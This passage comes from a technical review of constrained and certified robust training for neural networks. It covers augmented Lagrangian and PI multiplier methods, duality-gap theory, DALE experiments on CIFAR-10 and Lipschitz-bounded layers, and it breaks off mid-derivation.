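An older remedy changes the function that the network minimises. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty with coefficient $c$. Writing $f$ for the clean loss, $e$ for the violation and $[\cdot]_+$ for the larger of a number and zero, it is

$$L_c(\theta,\lambda)=f+\frac{1}{2c}\Big([\lambda+c\,e]_+^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

While $\lambda+ce$ is positive, this equals $f+\lambda e+\tfrac c2 e^2$. Once the constraint holds with more than $\lambda/c$ to spare, the penalty stops pushing. The updates are

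$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_\theta\big(\nabla f+[\lambda_t+c\,e_t]_+\nabla e\big),$$
$$\lambda_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{c}\Big)\lambda_t+\frac{\eta}{c}\,[\lambda_t+c\,e_{t+1}]_+,\qquad 0<\eta\le c.$$

In the second line, the multiplier changes by $\eta e_{t+1}$, as in plain ascent, whenever the bracket is positive.

The quadratic penalty adds positive curvature to the cosine problem. At $b=0.6$ it changes the second derivative from −1.25 to $-1.25+0.64c$, which is positive for any $c$ above 1.95. The solution is then a local minimum, and gradient descent can converge to it. For a general level $b$, $c$ must exceed $(1-b^2)^{-3/2}$, which is 4.6 at $b=0.8$ and 12.1 at $b=0.9$.

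### Two methods with the same effect

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the two remedies are closely related. The reason is easiest to see for an equality constraint, where no multiplier needs a floor at zero. In the augmented method, the network's gradient step uses the coefficient $m_t=\lambda_t+c\,e_t$. Since $\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}+\eta e_t$, this coefficient changes by

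$$m_t-m_{t-1}=\eta\,e_t+c\,(e_t-e_{t-1}),$$

which is the PI update with $\omega=c$. Both methods therefore train the network with the same sequence of gradients, provided ω and $c$ are constant and equal and the starting multipliers match. This holds for any first-order optimiser, including Adam.

A limit on the verified loss is an inequality constraint, for which the result is weaker. The two methods apply the multiplier's floor at zero in different places, so their paths can differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both converge locally to the same solutions, as long as every constraint that is exactly at its limit has a strictly positive multiplier. Under further regularity conditions, if ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, every strict local solution of the constrained problem can be reached from nearby, and every stable point is such a solution. These theorems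 assume twice-differentiable functions. ReLU networks and their IBP bounds are not differentiable everywhere, so the theorems can guide certified training but don't guarantee its behaviour. A local solution may also be much worse than the best network.

The equivalence assumes one network step per multiplier update. If the network takes several steps while λ stays fixed, only the first matches the augmented method. The rest minimise the ordinary Lagrangian, which lacks the augmented method's curvature. Updating λ once per epoch, the simple way to deal with batch noise, therefore loses the guarantee. Second-order optimisers also break the equivalence. In both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

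A designer also cannot determine the right gain in advance, because the threshold depends on the unknown solution. The gain of 12 that worked on the cosine problem up to $b=0.8$ would be slightly too small at $b=0.9$. A very large gain can make gradient descent diverge, which happens whenever the product of the step size and the second derivative exceeds 2. With $c=1000$ at $b=0.6$, the second derivative is about 639, so a step size of 0.01 is too large. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest raising $c$ gradually, using schedules that practitioners already use.

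High gains also amplify noise. With a standard error of 0.09 in the batch average, a gain of 12 would make λ fluctuate by about 1 from batch to batch. Noise also affects the explicit augmented method, which squares the batch average. The mean of a squared estimate exceeds the square of its mean by the estimate's variance.

Sohrabi and colleagues had this problem when training a classifier on census data, with constraints requiring equal rates of positive predictions across ten groups. PI control was unstable even though they updated the multipliers only once per epoch, on the full training set. They stabilised it by replacing the current violation in the proportional term with a heavily smoothed average, and reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for plain ascent. Both methods cut the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%.

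### Constraining certified accuracy itself

A designer usually cares about certified accuracy, and the verified loss is only a stand-in for it. Suppose the requirement is that at most 40% of inputs go uncertified. A small change in the weights doesn't alter this share unless an input gains or loses its certificate, so the share's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot reduce it.

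Cotter and colleagues observe that only the network needs a gradient, while the multiplier needs only the value of the constraint. They train the network on a differentiable upper bound, the surrogate, and let the true count move the multiplier. Their examples are fairness and similar constraints on prediction rates, but the $\ln 2$ rule supplies a surrogate for certification, since the average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}/\ln 2$ is never below the uncertified share. With $u$ for that share, a simple version of the method is

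$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{\ln 2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}\Big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(u-0.4)\big).$$

A network with an average verified loss of 0.90 might leave 35% of inputs uncertified, which is within a limit of 40%. The surrogate only shows that the uncertified share is at most 0.90/0.693 = 130%, so a multiplier driven by the surrogate would rise even though the network meets the limit. A multiplier driven by the true count would fall, allowing training to improve the clean loss.

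Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that using a relaxed constraint to update both the weights and the multiplier can over-constrain the network or fail to enforce the original requirement. Because the verified loss is an upper bound, using it can only over-constrain the network.

The count can come from any verifier, since the multiplier update does not differentiate it. IBP supplies one during training without extra computation. A designer could also run a tighter verifier on a sample of inputs once per epoch. This would suit networks whose robustness IBP underestimates, such as those trained with MTL-IBP. With 500 inputs and a true share of 40%, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points.

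Cotter and colleagues prove a formal guarantee for their full method, which makes the weights on the objective and the constraints sum to 1 and uses a more elaborate multiplier update. If a routine nearly minimises the training loss at each step, a random mixture of the networks from different steps is close to optimal and close to feasible on average. A linear program can then reduce the mixture to at most one more network than there are constraints, so a single limit on certified accuracy needs at most two networks. The guarantee does not cover the final network on its own, and randomising between networks brings back the problems for certificates described in the previous section.

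### Evidence on reliability

In *Constrained Deep Networks*, Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) describe early work on image segmentation and human pose estimation in which simple quadratic penalties on constraint violations outperformed Lagrangian training. They attribute this partly to instability when stochastic training alternates with multiplier updates. Their method replaces explicit multipliers with a sequence of barrier-like losses whose penalty grows as a constraint nears its limit. In their segmentation tests, it was more accurate and more stable than the existing methods.

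Later results suggest the type of multiplier update accounts for much of the difference. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with each constrained layer limited to 30% of its parameters. Plain ascent left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, with 84.1% test accuracy. PI control left them between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above it, with 86.2% accuracy. But the result depended on the gain. In tests with a single limit for the whole network, higher gains steadily reduced the overshoot until the network no longer met the limit. With a finite training budget, the settings of the multiplier update therefore still affect which level the network reaches.

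Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) ran a stricter test in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*. They fitted a curve that had to be non-decreasing everywhere, using a separate multiplier at each of 200 training points, and checked it at 10,000 points. The plain Lagrangian avoided all violations in only 2 of 100 runs, the augmented Lagrangian in 73, and their own method, which trains a second network to supply valid target slopes, in all 100. They attribute the failures to multipliers falling to zero wherever the curve already satisfies the constraint, which leaves nothing to stop later training steps from pushing it back into violation. The same problem could affect certified training with one constraint per example. A single limit on the average verified loss is less vulnerable, because λ stays positive as long as meeting the limit worsens clean performance.

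### Evidence on tuning and cost

The most direct comparison with fixed weights uses the small classification task from the previous section, which has 400 two-dimensional points, a linear model and a 70% target for the average predicted probability of one class. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as dual step sizes. None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the dual step sizes did. The five smallest step sizes, including zero, moved λ too slowly to reach the target in 10,000 steps. Accuracy was 84% at the target but only 74% with the closest fixed weight, which overshot it.

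As the previous section noted, a finer grid may well contain a suitable weight. It might be near 1.83, where λ settled in most of the adaptive runs. The comparison therefore shows only that a workable dual step size is easier to find than a workable weight.

A wide range of step sizes probably worked partly because every update used all the data, so batch noise did not affect λ. If the constraint estimate had a standard error of 0.09, a dual step size of 100 would move λ by about 9 at random on each update. Even without noise, Sohrabi and colleagues found no step size at which plain ascent, momentum or Adam reached the correct multipliers on a small task with a separate constraint for each data point. PI control reached them with a gain above 1, and larger gains widened the range of step sizes that worked.

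The sparsity search from the first section used two runs to bracket the 50% target and five to narrow the range, then accepted a network at 50.5%. Missing the target would have mattered little here, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

Adapting the multiplier added little time to each run. Ramirez and colleagues measured median overheads of 5.2% on the probability task, from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds, and 1.6% on the sparsity task, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Seven fixed-weight runs on the sparsity task take about 57 minutes, nearly seven times as long as one adaptive run that reaches the limit on the first attempt.

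The relative overhead of adjusting the multiplier could be even smaller in certified training, because fixed-weight methods already compute the verified loss at every step. Adjusting it would save work only in the search for the weight, such as κ or α. The training radius, schedules and attack settings would still need tuning, and so would the dual step size and perhaps a proportional gain.

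## Guarantees and experiments for adaptive multipliers in robust training

Constrained-learning theory gives conditions under which a Lagrangian method comes close to the constrained optimum, even though neural network training is not convex. Researchers have applied the theory to robustness using attacks rather than certificates, so the experiments below measure empirical robustness. Only the subsection on IBP deals with certified bounds.

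### Why a rich model class has a small duality gap

A bulge in the trade-off curve creates a duality gap. Chamon and Ribeiro show that this gap shrinks as the model class becomes richer. They start by replacing the networks with a larger, convex set of functions, in which the average of any two members is also a member, and assume that each loss is convex in the function's output. Each loss of an averaged function is then no higher than the average of the two original functions' losses, so the trade-off curve over this set has no bulge. If some function in the set also strictly satisfies the constraint, the duality gap is zero.

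Networks don't form such a set, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their outputs. But a rich class contains a network within some small distance γ of every function in the set. If the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of output, swapping the function for the network changes each loss by at most $M\gamma$. To make sure the network still meets the limit, the argument tightens the limit by $M\gamma$ beforehand. With one constraint, the resulting error is at most

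$$(1+\tilde\lambda)\,M\gamma,$$

where $\tilde\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier of the tightened problem over functions. The 1 covers the change in the objective, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the price of tightening the limit.

In the earlier example with networks A, B and C, a rich class would have to contain a network close to the average of A and C. That network's clean loss would be at most about 0.4, so B, with a loss of 0.5, would no longer be the best choice at that limit.

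It is hard to estimate how small the error is in practice. The slope of cross-entropy grows without bound as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so the theorem needs a restriction such as a minimum predicted probability. With a minimum of 0.01, $M$ is 100. If γ is 0.001 and $\tilde\lambda$ is 1, the error term is 0.2, which is large for an average loss. Chamon and Ribeiro add that standard estimates of the multipliers are often too loose to be informative. The theorem explains why larger networks should have smaller gaps, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the gap for a particular network.

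Sampling adds a separate error ζ, since training sees only a finite data set. To keep this error below ζ with probability $1-\delta$, the theorem requires a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\zeta^2},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of examples that the networks can label in every possible way. Halving the error takes four times as much data. For networks with many more weights than training images, this formula usually asks for far more data than anyone has.

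### A theorem for worst-case loss

Chamon and Ribeiro treat attacked images as samples from a fixed distribution, although a real attack changes with the network. Robey and colleagues put the worst-case loss into the theorem directly. They minimise it subject to a limit ρ on the average clean loss. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the same argument applies. They assume that some network has a clean loss below $\rho-M\gamma$. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, two statements then hold:

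$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\le M\gamma+(1+\bar\lambda)\max(\zeta_{\text{rob}},\zeta_{\text{clean}}),$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^\dagger}(x),y)\big]\le\rho+\zeta_{\text{clean}}\quad\text{for some }\theta^\dagger\text{ that minimises the Lagrangian at }\hat\lambda^\star.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P^\star$ | Lowest worst-case loss of any network that meets the clean limit |
| $\hat D^\star$ | Highest lower bound that the Lagrangian gives on the training sample |
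| $\hat\lambda^\star$ | The multiplier that attains this bound |
| γ | Distance within which some network matches any weighted average of two others |
| $\zeta_{\text{rob}},\ \zeta_{\text{clean}}$ | Largest difference between sample average and true average, for the worst-case and clean losses |
| $\bar\lambda$ | The larger of $\hat\lambda^\star$ and the optimal multiplier over averaged networks |

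The term $M\gamma$ in the first inequality looks too small. The proof tightens the clean limit by $M\gamma$ but later compares the two Lagrangians without accounting for the tightening. Accounting for it changes the term to $(1+\tilde\lambda)M\gamma$, as in Chamon and Ribeiro's result.

Robey and colleagues also bound the optimal multiplier. If a network has zero clean loss and a worst-case loss of $R$, its Lagrangian is $R-\lambda\rho$, where $\rho$ is the limit on clean loss. At the optimal multiplier, the Lagrangian cannot fall below the optimal worst-case loss, which is at least zero, so $\lambda^\star\le R/\rho$. With $R=8$, the bound is 10 when $\rho=0.8$ and 80 when $\rho=0.1$. A stricter clean limit can therefore make the guarantee much weaker.

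The sampling terms are also less certain for robust losses than for clean ones. Robey and colleagues cite growing evidence that sample averages of the worst-case loss converge for neural networks, but their theorem assumes it.

### Which minimisers meet the limit

The second inequality guarantees only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian is nearly feasible, and training may return a different one. At λ = 0.5, for example, networks A and C have the same weighted sum and both minimise the Lagrangian. With a limit of 1.1 on the verified loss, A exceeds the limit by 0.4 and C is 0.4 below it. C satisfies the guarantee, but training could equally return A. C also has a clean loss of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the best feasible network. Robey and colleagues' first inequality doesn't rule out this gap, because it compares optimal values and does not bound the objective of the nearly feasible minimiser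 in the second inequality.

The trouble comes from a kink at λ = 0.5 in the minimum of the Lagrangian as a function of λ. The minimum rises at a rate of 0.4, which is A's violation, as λ increases towards 0.5, then falls at the same rate, which is C's slack. If the peak were smooth and λ positive, the slope there would be zero and every minimiser would meet the limit exactly.

With a single constraint, some weighted average of the minimisers' constraint values meets the limit, so at least one minimiser must meet it too. This reasoning fails with several constraints. If one minimiser exceeds the first limit by 0.2 and has 0.2 to spare on the second, and another does the reverse, their average values meet both limits but neither network does. This could happen when a designer sets a separate robustness limit for each class. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*,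 Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) identify this averaging as the basic obstacle to feasibility guarantees without convexity. They prove exact guarantees when the peak is smooth, but for kernel methods rather than neural networks.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, give a result for every minimiser at the optimal multiplier. Let $g$ be the constrained loss and $\phi^\star$ the best feasible function in the convex set. For one constraint, their bound has the form

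$$|g(f_\theta)-g(\phi^\star)|\le K\sqrt{M\gamma\,(1+\lambda^\star)},$$

where $K$ depends on the curvature of the losses and the size of the multipliers. Since $g(\phi^\star)$ is within the limit, no minimiser can exceed the limit by more than the right-hand side. The square root makes progress slow: with everything else fixed, a bound ten times smaller requires an approximation a hundred times better.

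The stronger conclusion also requires the objective to be strongly convex in the function's output and all the losses to be smooth. Cross-entropy computed from class scores is not strongly convex, because adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. A worst-case loss is usually not smooth, because it has kinks where the most damaging perturbation changes. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover robust training, although it suggests why larger networks might cause fewer violations.

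Elenter and colleagues tested this on a fairness task, predicting reoffending while limiting the effect of gender and race on the prediction. After accuracy settled, training still violated at least one constraint in 85% of iterations. Even so, the final network had about the same accuracy and constraint values as one chosen at random from the training iterations. Increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

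Training also has to find the right multiplier. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that an algorithm gets close to the optimal value of the Lagrangian if it nearly minimises the training loss before each multiplier update. They acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold when the algorithm alternates small steps on the weights and the multiplier, as practical methods do.

### Whether the theory covers IBP

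These theorems do not directly apply when the verified loss replaces the worst-case loss, because they assume that each loss depends only on the function the network computes. The true worst-case loss meets this assumption, but the IBP loss also depends on which weights compute the function.

For example, suppose we add two extra copies of the second hidden unit to the two-unit network from the first section, with output weights $k$ and $-k$. The copies cancel on every input, so the network computes the same function. But at radius 0.2, IBP bounds each copy separately by [1.1, 1.9], so the lower bound on the margin falls from −0.2 to $-0.2-0.8k$. With $k=1$, the verified loss rises from 0.80 to 1.31, and it grows without limit as $k$ increases. Because the same function can have many different verified losses, it makes no sense to ask whether the verified loss is convex in the function.

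Chamon and colleagues extend the theory to non-convex losses, but these losses still take the network's output as their argument. We therefore infer from the stated assumptions that the theorems do not cover interval bound propagation (IBP).

A different construction, also an inference, recovers part of the result. It places two networks side by side in one wider network, with no connections between them. The final layer adds β times the first network's scores to $1-\beta$ times the second's. IBP's lower bound on each margin equals the same weighted average of the two networks' bounds. Cross-entropy is convex in the margins, so neither the clean loss nor the verified loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' losses.

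For example, the one-unit network from the first section computes the same function near the input as the original two-unit network and has an IBP margin of 0.2. Combining the two networks equally gives a margin of 0 and a verified loss of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 average of their separate losses.

With no limit on width, the trade-off curve for IBP would therefore be convex, and a strictly feasible problem would have no duality gap. At a fixed width $w$, reaching a point on the convex envelope takes at most two networks, and these fit side by side in a network of width $2w$. Let $P_w(b)$ be the best clean loss at width $w$ under a verified-loss limit $b$, and $D_w(b)$ the best lower bound from the Lagrangian. Then $P_{2w}(b)\le D_w(b)$, so

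$$P_w(b)-D_w(b)\;\le\;P_w(b)-P_{2w}(b).$$

The duality gap is at most the improvement in the best clean loss from doubling the width. If a wider network would barely help, the gap is small even if the curve has a bulge. But nobody can compute the best loss at either width exactly. Comparing trained networks of the two widths gives only a rough estimate of the improvement, because gradient descent may miss the optimum at either width.

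Strict feasibility is also a stronger assumption here than in Robey and colleagues' problem. Ordinary training can usually bring clean loss well below its limit, but a limit on verified loss may be so low that no available network meets it.

### DALE on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues turned their theory into a training method called DALE, for dual adversarial learning. For each batch, it perturbs the images with several noisy gradient steps that raise the loss, keeping the perturbations within the radius. The noise makes DALE sample from many damaging perturbations instead of searching for a single worst one. It then updates the network's weights and adjusts the multiplier. The multiplier applies to the clean loss, so it rises when the network is not accurate enough on clean images.

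They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at radius 8/255 and tested it with 20 steps of PGD. They also ran DALE with a fixed multiplier. For comparison, they retrained networks with earlier methods, including TRADES, which uses a fixed weight to balance clean accuracy against robustness.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
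| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 0.1 | 93.0 | 1.5 |
| DALE, limit 0.3 | 88.7 | 31.2 |
| DALE, limit 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, limit 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 |
| DALE, limit 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| DALE, limit 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, limit 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE, fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| DALE, fixed weight 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| DALE, fixed weight 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| DALE, fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

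Two of these rows are uncertain. Robey and colleagues list the 82.1% and 51.7% result under a limit of 1.0 in one table and 1.1 in two others. They also give the clean accuracy at a limit of 0.8 as 85.0% in two tables and 83.8% in a third.

The limit controls the trade-off. Loosening it from 0.1 to 1.0 takes the network from almost no resistance to attack to more than 50% accuracy under PGD. However, the limit does not fully determine clean accuracy. By the $\ln 2$ rule from the first section, a limit of 0.1 guarantees at most 14% error on the data the average covers, and any limit above 0.69 gives no guarantee on error. At a limit of 1.0, clean accuracy was 87.2% when DALE used one noisy step per perturbation and 82.2% when it used ten.

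A larger network, ResNet-50, did best at a limit of 0.6, with 86.1% clean accuracy and 52.0% under attack. Loosening the limit to 1.1 lowered these to 80.4% and 49.9%. A looser limit cannot raise the lowest attainable worst-case loss, so the decline must have some other cause, such as imperfect optimisation or overfitting.

### What the fixed-weight runs leave open

Robey and colleagues conclude from the fixed-weight runs that DALE's strong robustness depends on updating the multiplier during training, but the evidence is thin. Compared with a fixed weight of 0.1, the adaptive run at limit 0.8 was 0.6 points more accurate under attack but 1.4 points less accurate on clean data. The run at limit 1.0 gained 2.2 points under attack and lost 4.3 on clean data. Both runs gave up clean accuracy for robustness, so they don't show that adapting the multiplier gives a better trade-off. At limits of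 0.5 and 0.6, the adaptive runs were worse than the fixed weight of 0.1 on both measures.

The range of fixed weights was also too narrow. Accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 49.5% as the weight on clean loss fell from 1.0 to 0.1, the smallest value that Robey and colleagues tried. A smaller weight might have matched the adaptive runs at looser limits. The obvious fixed weight to test is the value at which the adaptive multiplier settled, but the comparison did not include it unless it equalled one of the ten weights tried.

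Robey and colleagues give no error bars. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling standard error of about 0.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The gain of 0.6 points at limit 0.8 amounts to 60 images.

DALE had much of its advantage over earlier methods even without adapting the multiplier. With a fixed weight of 0.1, its clean accuracy was 5.7 points higher than that of TRADES, and its accuracy under attack was nearly the same. The adaptive version still needed tuning, including a search for the dual step size. Robey and colleagues trained for 200 epochs so that the multiplier could settle before the first cut in the learning rate. An epoch of DALE took about 421 seconds, the same as TRADES but about 46% longer than PGD training.

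Twenty steps of PGD is a fairly weak test, and stronger attacks could lower the scores and change the ranking of the methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, in a later comparison of attacks, with 100 iterations and five restarts. Even a high score against AutoAttack would not certify that a network is robust.

### Limits on attacked examples

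Chamon and Ribeiro tested the reverse arrangement, which minimises the clean loss while limiting the loss on attacked images. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Ordinary training gave 93.5% clean accuracy, but PGD at radius 0.04 made the network misclassify every test image. Adding the constraint made the network more robust, and training at a larger radius increased robustness further but lowered clean accuracy. Accuracy still dropped abruptly once the attack became strong enough. Drawing the training radius at random made the decline more gradual but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

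To save time, training evaluated the constraint with only five PGD steps and no restarts, while the test attack used 50 steps and ten restarts. A network could therefore meet the limit during training and still exceed it under the test attack.

In *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, Zhao and Kronqvist (2024) apply constraints to individual adversarial examples. They start with a trained network and look for the smallest change to its weights that makes it classify a given set of adversarial examples correctly without raising the training loss. They use cutting planes, which approximate the allowed set of weights with linear inequalities, instead of multipliers. They note that the problem may have no solution unless they relax the limit on training loss.

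They also prove that, if the problem has a solution, some finite set of examples is enough to make the network robust around every training image it originally classified correctly. The proof covers the region around each image with neighbourhoods of radius about $\delta/L$, within which the prediction cannot change. Here $\delta$ is the required margin and $L$ bounds how fast the outputs can change. With their example value of $\delta=10^{-5}$ and an optimistic $L=1$, covering a radius of 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 image would take more than $10^{10{,}000}$ examples. A small set of corrected examples can improve empirical robustness, but it cannot provide a certificate this way.

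### A test with a certified constraint

None of these experiments uses an adaptive multiplier to limit a certified bound. A direct test could use IBP training on CIFAR-10 at radii 2/255 and 8/255, with the same architecture and radius schedule throughout. The experimenter would first train networks with a range of fixed weights and record each network's verified loss. Some of these losses would serve as limits for the adaptive runs, so the limits are known to be attainable. Both methods should have the same computing budget, including the runs to tune the dual step size.

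The experiment would mainly compare clean loss at equal verified loss, on images not used for training or tuning. A complete verifier would then measure certified accuracy. Setting limits on verified loss between the values reached by neighbouring fixed weights would test whether adaptation reaches trade-offs that the fixed weights miss, although any gap would have to be confirmed with more closely spaced fixed weights.

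Two control runs would help explain any advantage of an adaptive multiplier. One would train from the start with the multiplier fixed at the adaptive run's final value. If it did equally well, adaptation would have saved a search for the multiplier but would not have produced a better network. The other would use the adaptive run's recorded sequence of multiplier values with a new random seed. If only this second run matched the adaptive run, the benefit would come from changing the multiplier over time, and a preset schedule could reproduce it.

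The test would need more runs than is usual in this field. If results varied between seeds as much as Kaulen and colleagues found, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Ten runs per method would reduce it to about 0.2, which would usually be enough to detect a half-point difference.

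## Enforcing a robustness limit through the network's weights

Fixed loss weights and adaptive multipliers act on a loss averaged over the training data. A trainer can instead restrict the network's weights to limit how fast the output can change at any input, including inputs outside the training data. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate of this change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, groups methods for controlling it by whether they act on the weights, the gradients, the activation functions, the margins between classes or the architecture. A Lipschitz bound can certify robustness, but several of the experiments below report only clean accuracy and the size of the bound, not certified accuracy.

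### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2\qquad\text{for all inputs }x\text{ and }x'.$$

Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so every method here uses an upper bound, which is enough to certify robustness.

Suppose a perturbation δ moves the vector of class scores by a distance $d$. The margin between two classes falls furthest when one score drops by $d/\sqrt2$ and the other rises by the same amount, which costs $\sqrt2\,d$. Since $d$ is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, the prediction cannot change as long as

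$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where the margin is the smallest one over any wrong class. With $L=1$, a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of about 0.354. A radius of 36/255, a common test on CIFAR-10, needs a margin of about 0.2. Once $L$ is known, a certificate takes one ordinary run of the network.

These radii are measured in the Euclidean norm, so the results are not comparable with the maximum-norm results in earlier sections. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, a Euclidean certificate of 36/255 covers changes of only up to about 0.65/255 each.

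The factor $\sqrt2$ is a worst case over all pairs of classes. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari et al., 2023) bounds the Lipschitz constant of each score difference separately and divides each margin by its own constant. On the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the average constant for a pair was 11.3, compared with 23.4 for $\sqrt2L$, so the same margin certifies about twice the radius. On MNIST, the average was 64, compared with 420 for $\sqrt2L$.

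### Why multiplying layer norms is loose

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the norm of its weight matrix (in the Euclidean case, its largest singular value), and a ReLU's constant is 1.

The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, the function $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A network can compute it by mapping $x$ to $(x,-x)$, applying a ReLU to each entry and adding the results. Each of the two linear layers has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2, and every certified radius computed from it is half what the true constant would give.

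Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove for the maximum norm that no arrangement of linear layers and ReLUs computes $|x|$ with a product below 2. They add the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line to the sizes of its slopes at the two ends, and show that the total is at most twice the product. For $|x|$ the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turns has a total of 20, so its product is at least 10, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

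Fazlyab and colleagues tighten the bound by splitting each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|$. They merge the linear parts with the neighbouring weight matrices before taking norms. For one hidden layer with weight matrices $W$ and $G$, the bound becomes $\tfrac12\|GW\|+\tfrac12\|G\|\|W\|$. In the $|x|$ network, $GW=0$, so the bound is 1. They prove this bound is never worse than the product of the norms.

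### Projecting each layer after an update

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, give every layer the same limit $s$ on its norm. Training takes an ordinary gradient step, which may push a weight matrix over the limit, and then rescales the matrix:

$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|/s)}.$$

If the limit is 2 and a step raises the norm to 2.5, the projection divides the matrix by 1.25. It leaves a matrix within the limit unchanged. A plain network with $d$ layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $s^d$ after every step. Batch normalisation also rescales the signal, so its scaling factors need the same treatment.

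The norm determines how firm the guarantee is. In the maximum norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is quick to compute exactly. For the Euclidean norm, Gouk and colleagues estimate the largest singular value by repeated multiplication, which never overestimates it. They used one repetition per step, and when they later computed the exact norms of a CIFAR-10 network trained with a limit of 4, some layers exceeded the limit. A Euclidean certificate therefore requires recomputing the norms accurately after training.

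The projection adds only a few per cent to the training time. Its effect on accuracy varied. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean limit raised the accuracy of a VGG19 network (a standard convolutional design) from 88.39% to 88.98%. When both versions used batch normalisation, accuracy rose from 90.45% to 93.25%. The same limit lowered a similar network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 96.95% to 96.59%, and the maximum-norm limit lowered accuracy on one tabular data set from 82.27% to 76.41%.

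All these figures are clean accuracies. Gouk and colleagues wanted better generalisation rather than certificates, and their limits were too loose to certify anything useful. With 19 layers and a limit of 4 per layer, the product could reach $4^{19}$, about 270 billion. Certifying deep networks this way requires a limit close to 1 for each layer.

### Layers that meet the limit for any parameter values

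Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 makes training harder, because each layer can then shrink the gradient during backpropagation but cannot enlarge it. If each of 20 layers shrinks the gradient by a tenth, only 12% of it reaches the first layer. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) follows earlier work in using orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector, including the gradient.

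A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix, so training needs no projection step. The Cayley transform, for example, takes any matrix $A$ with $A^\top=-A$ and returns $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$, which is always orthogonal. Gradient descent can freely change the entries of $A$ above the diagonal, which determine the rest.

ReLUs would still lose part of the gradient, so these networks use activations such as MaxMin, which sorts each pair of values into descending order. Sorting also removes the difficulty with $|x|$. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin turns this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a final layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. Both linear layers have norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1.

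A different construction keeps the ReLU and builds the limit into a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a form that reduces, for ReLUs, to

$$h(x)=x-W^\top T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),$$

where $T$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and $2T^{-1}-WW^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues. Setting each entry of $T$ to 2 divided by the sum of absolute values in the matching row of $WW^\top$ meets this condition for any $W$ without a zero row. To see why the layer is safe, let $\Delta r$ be the change in the ReLU outputs when the input changes by $\Delta x$. Then

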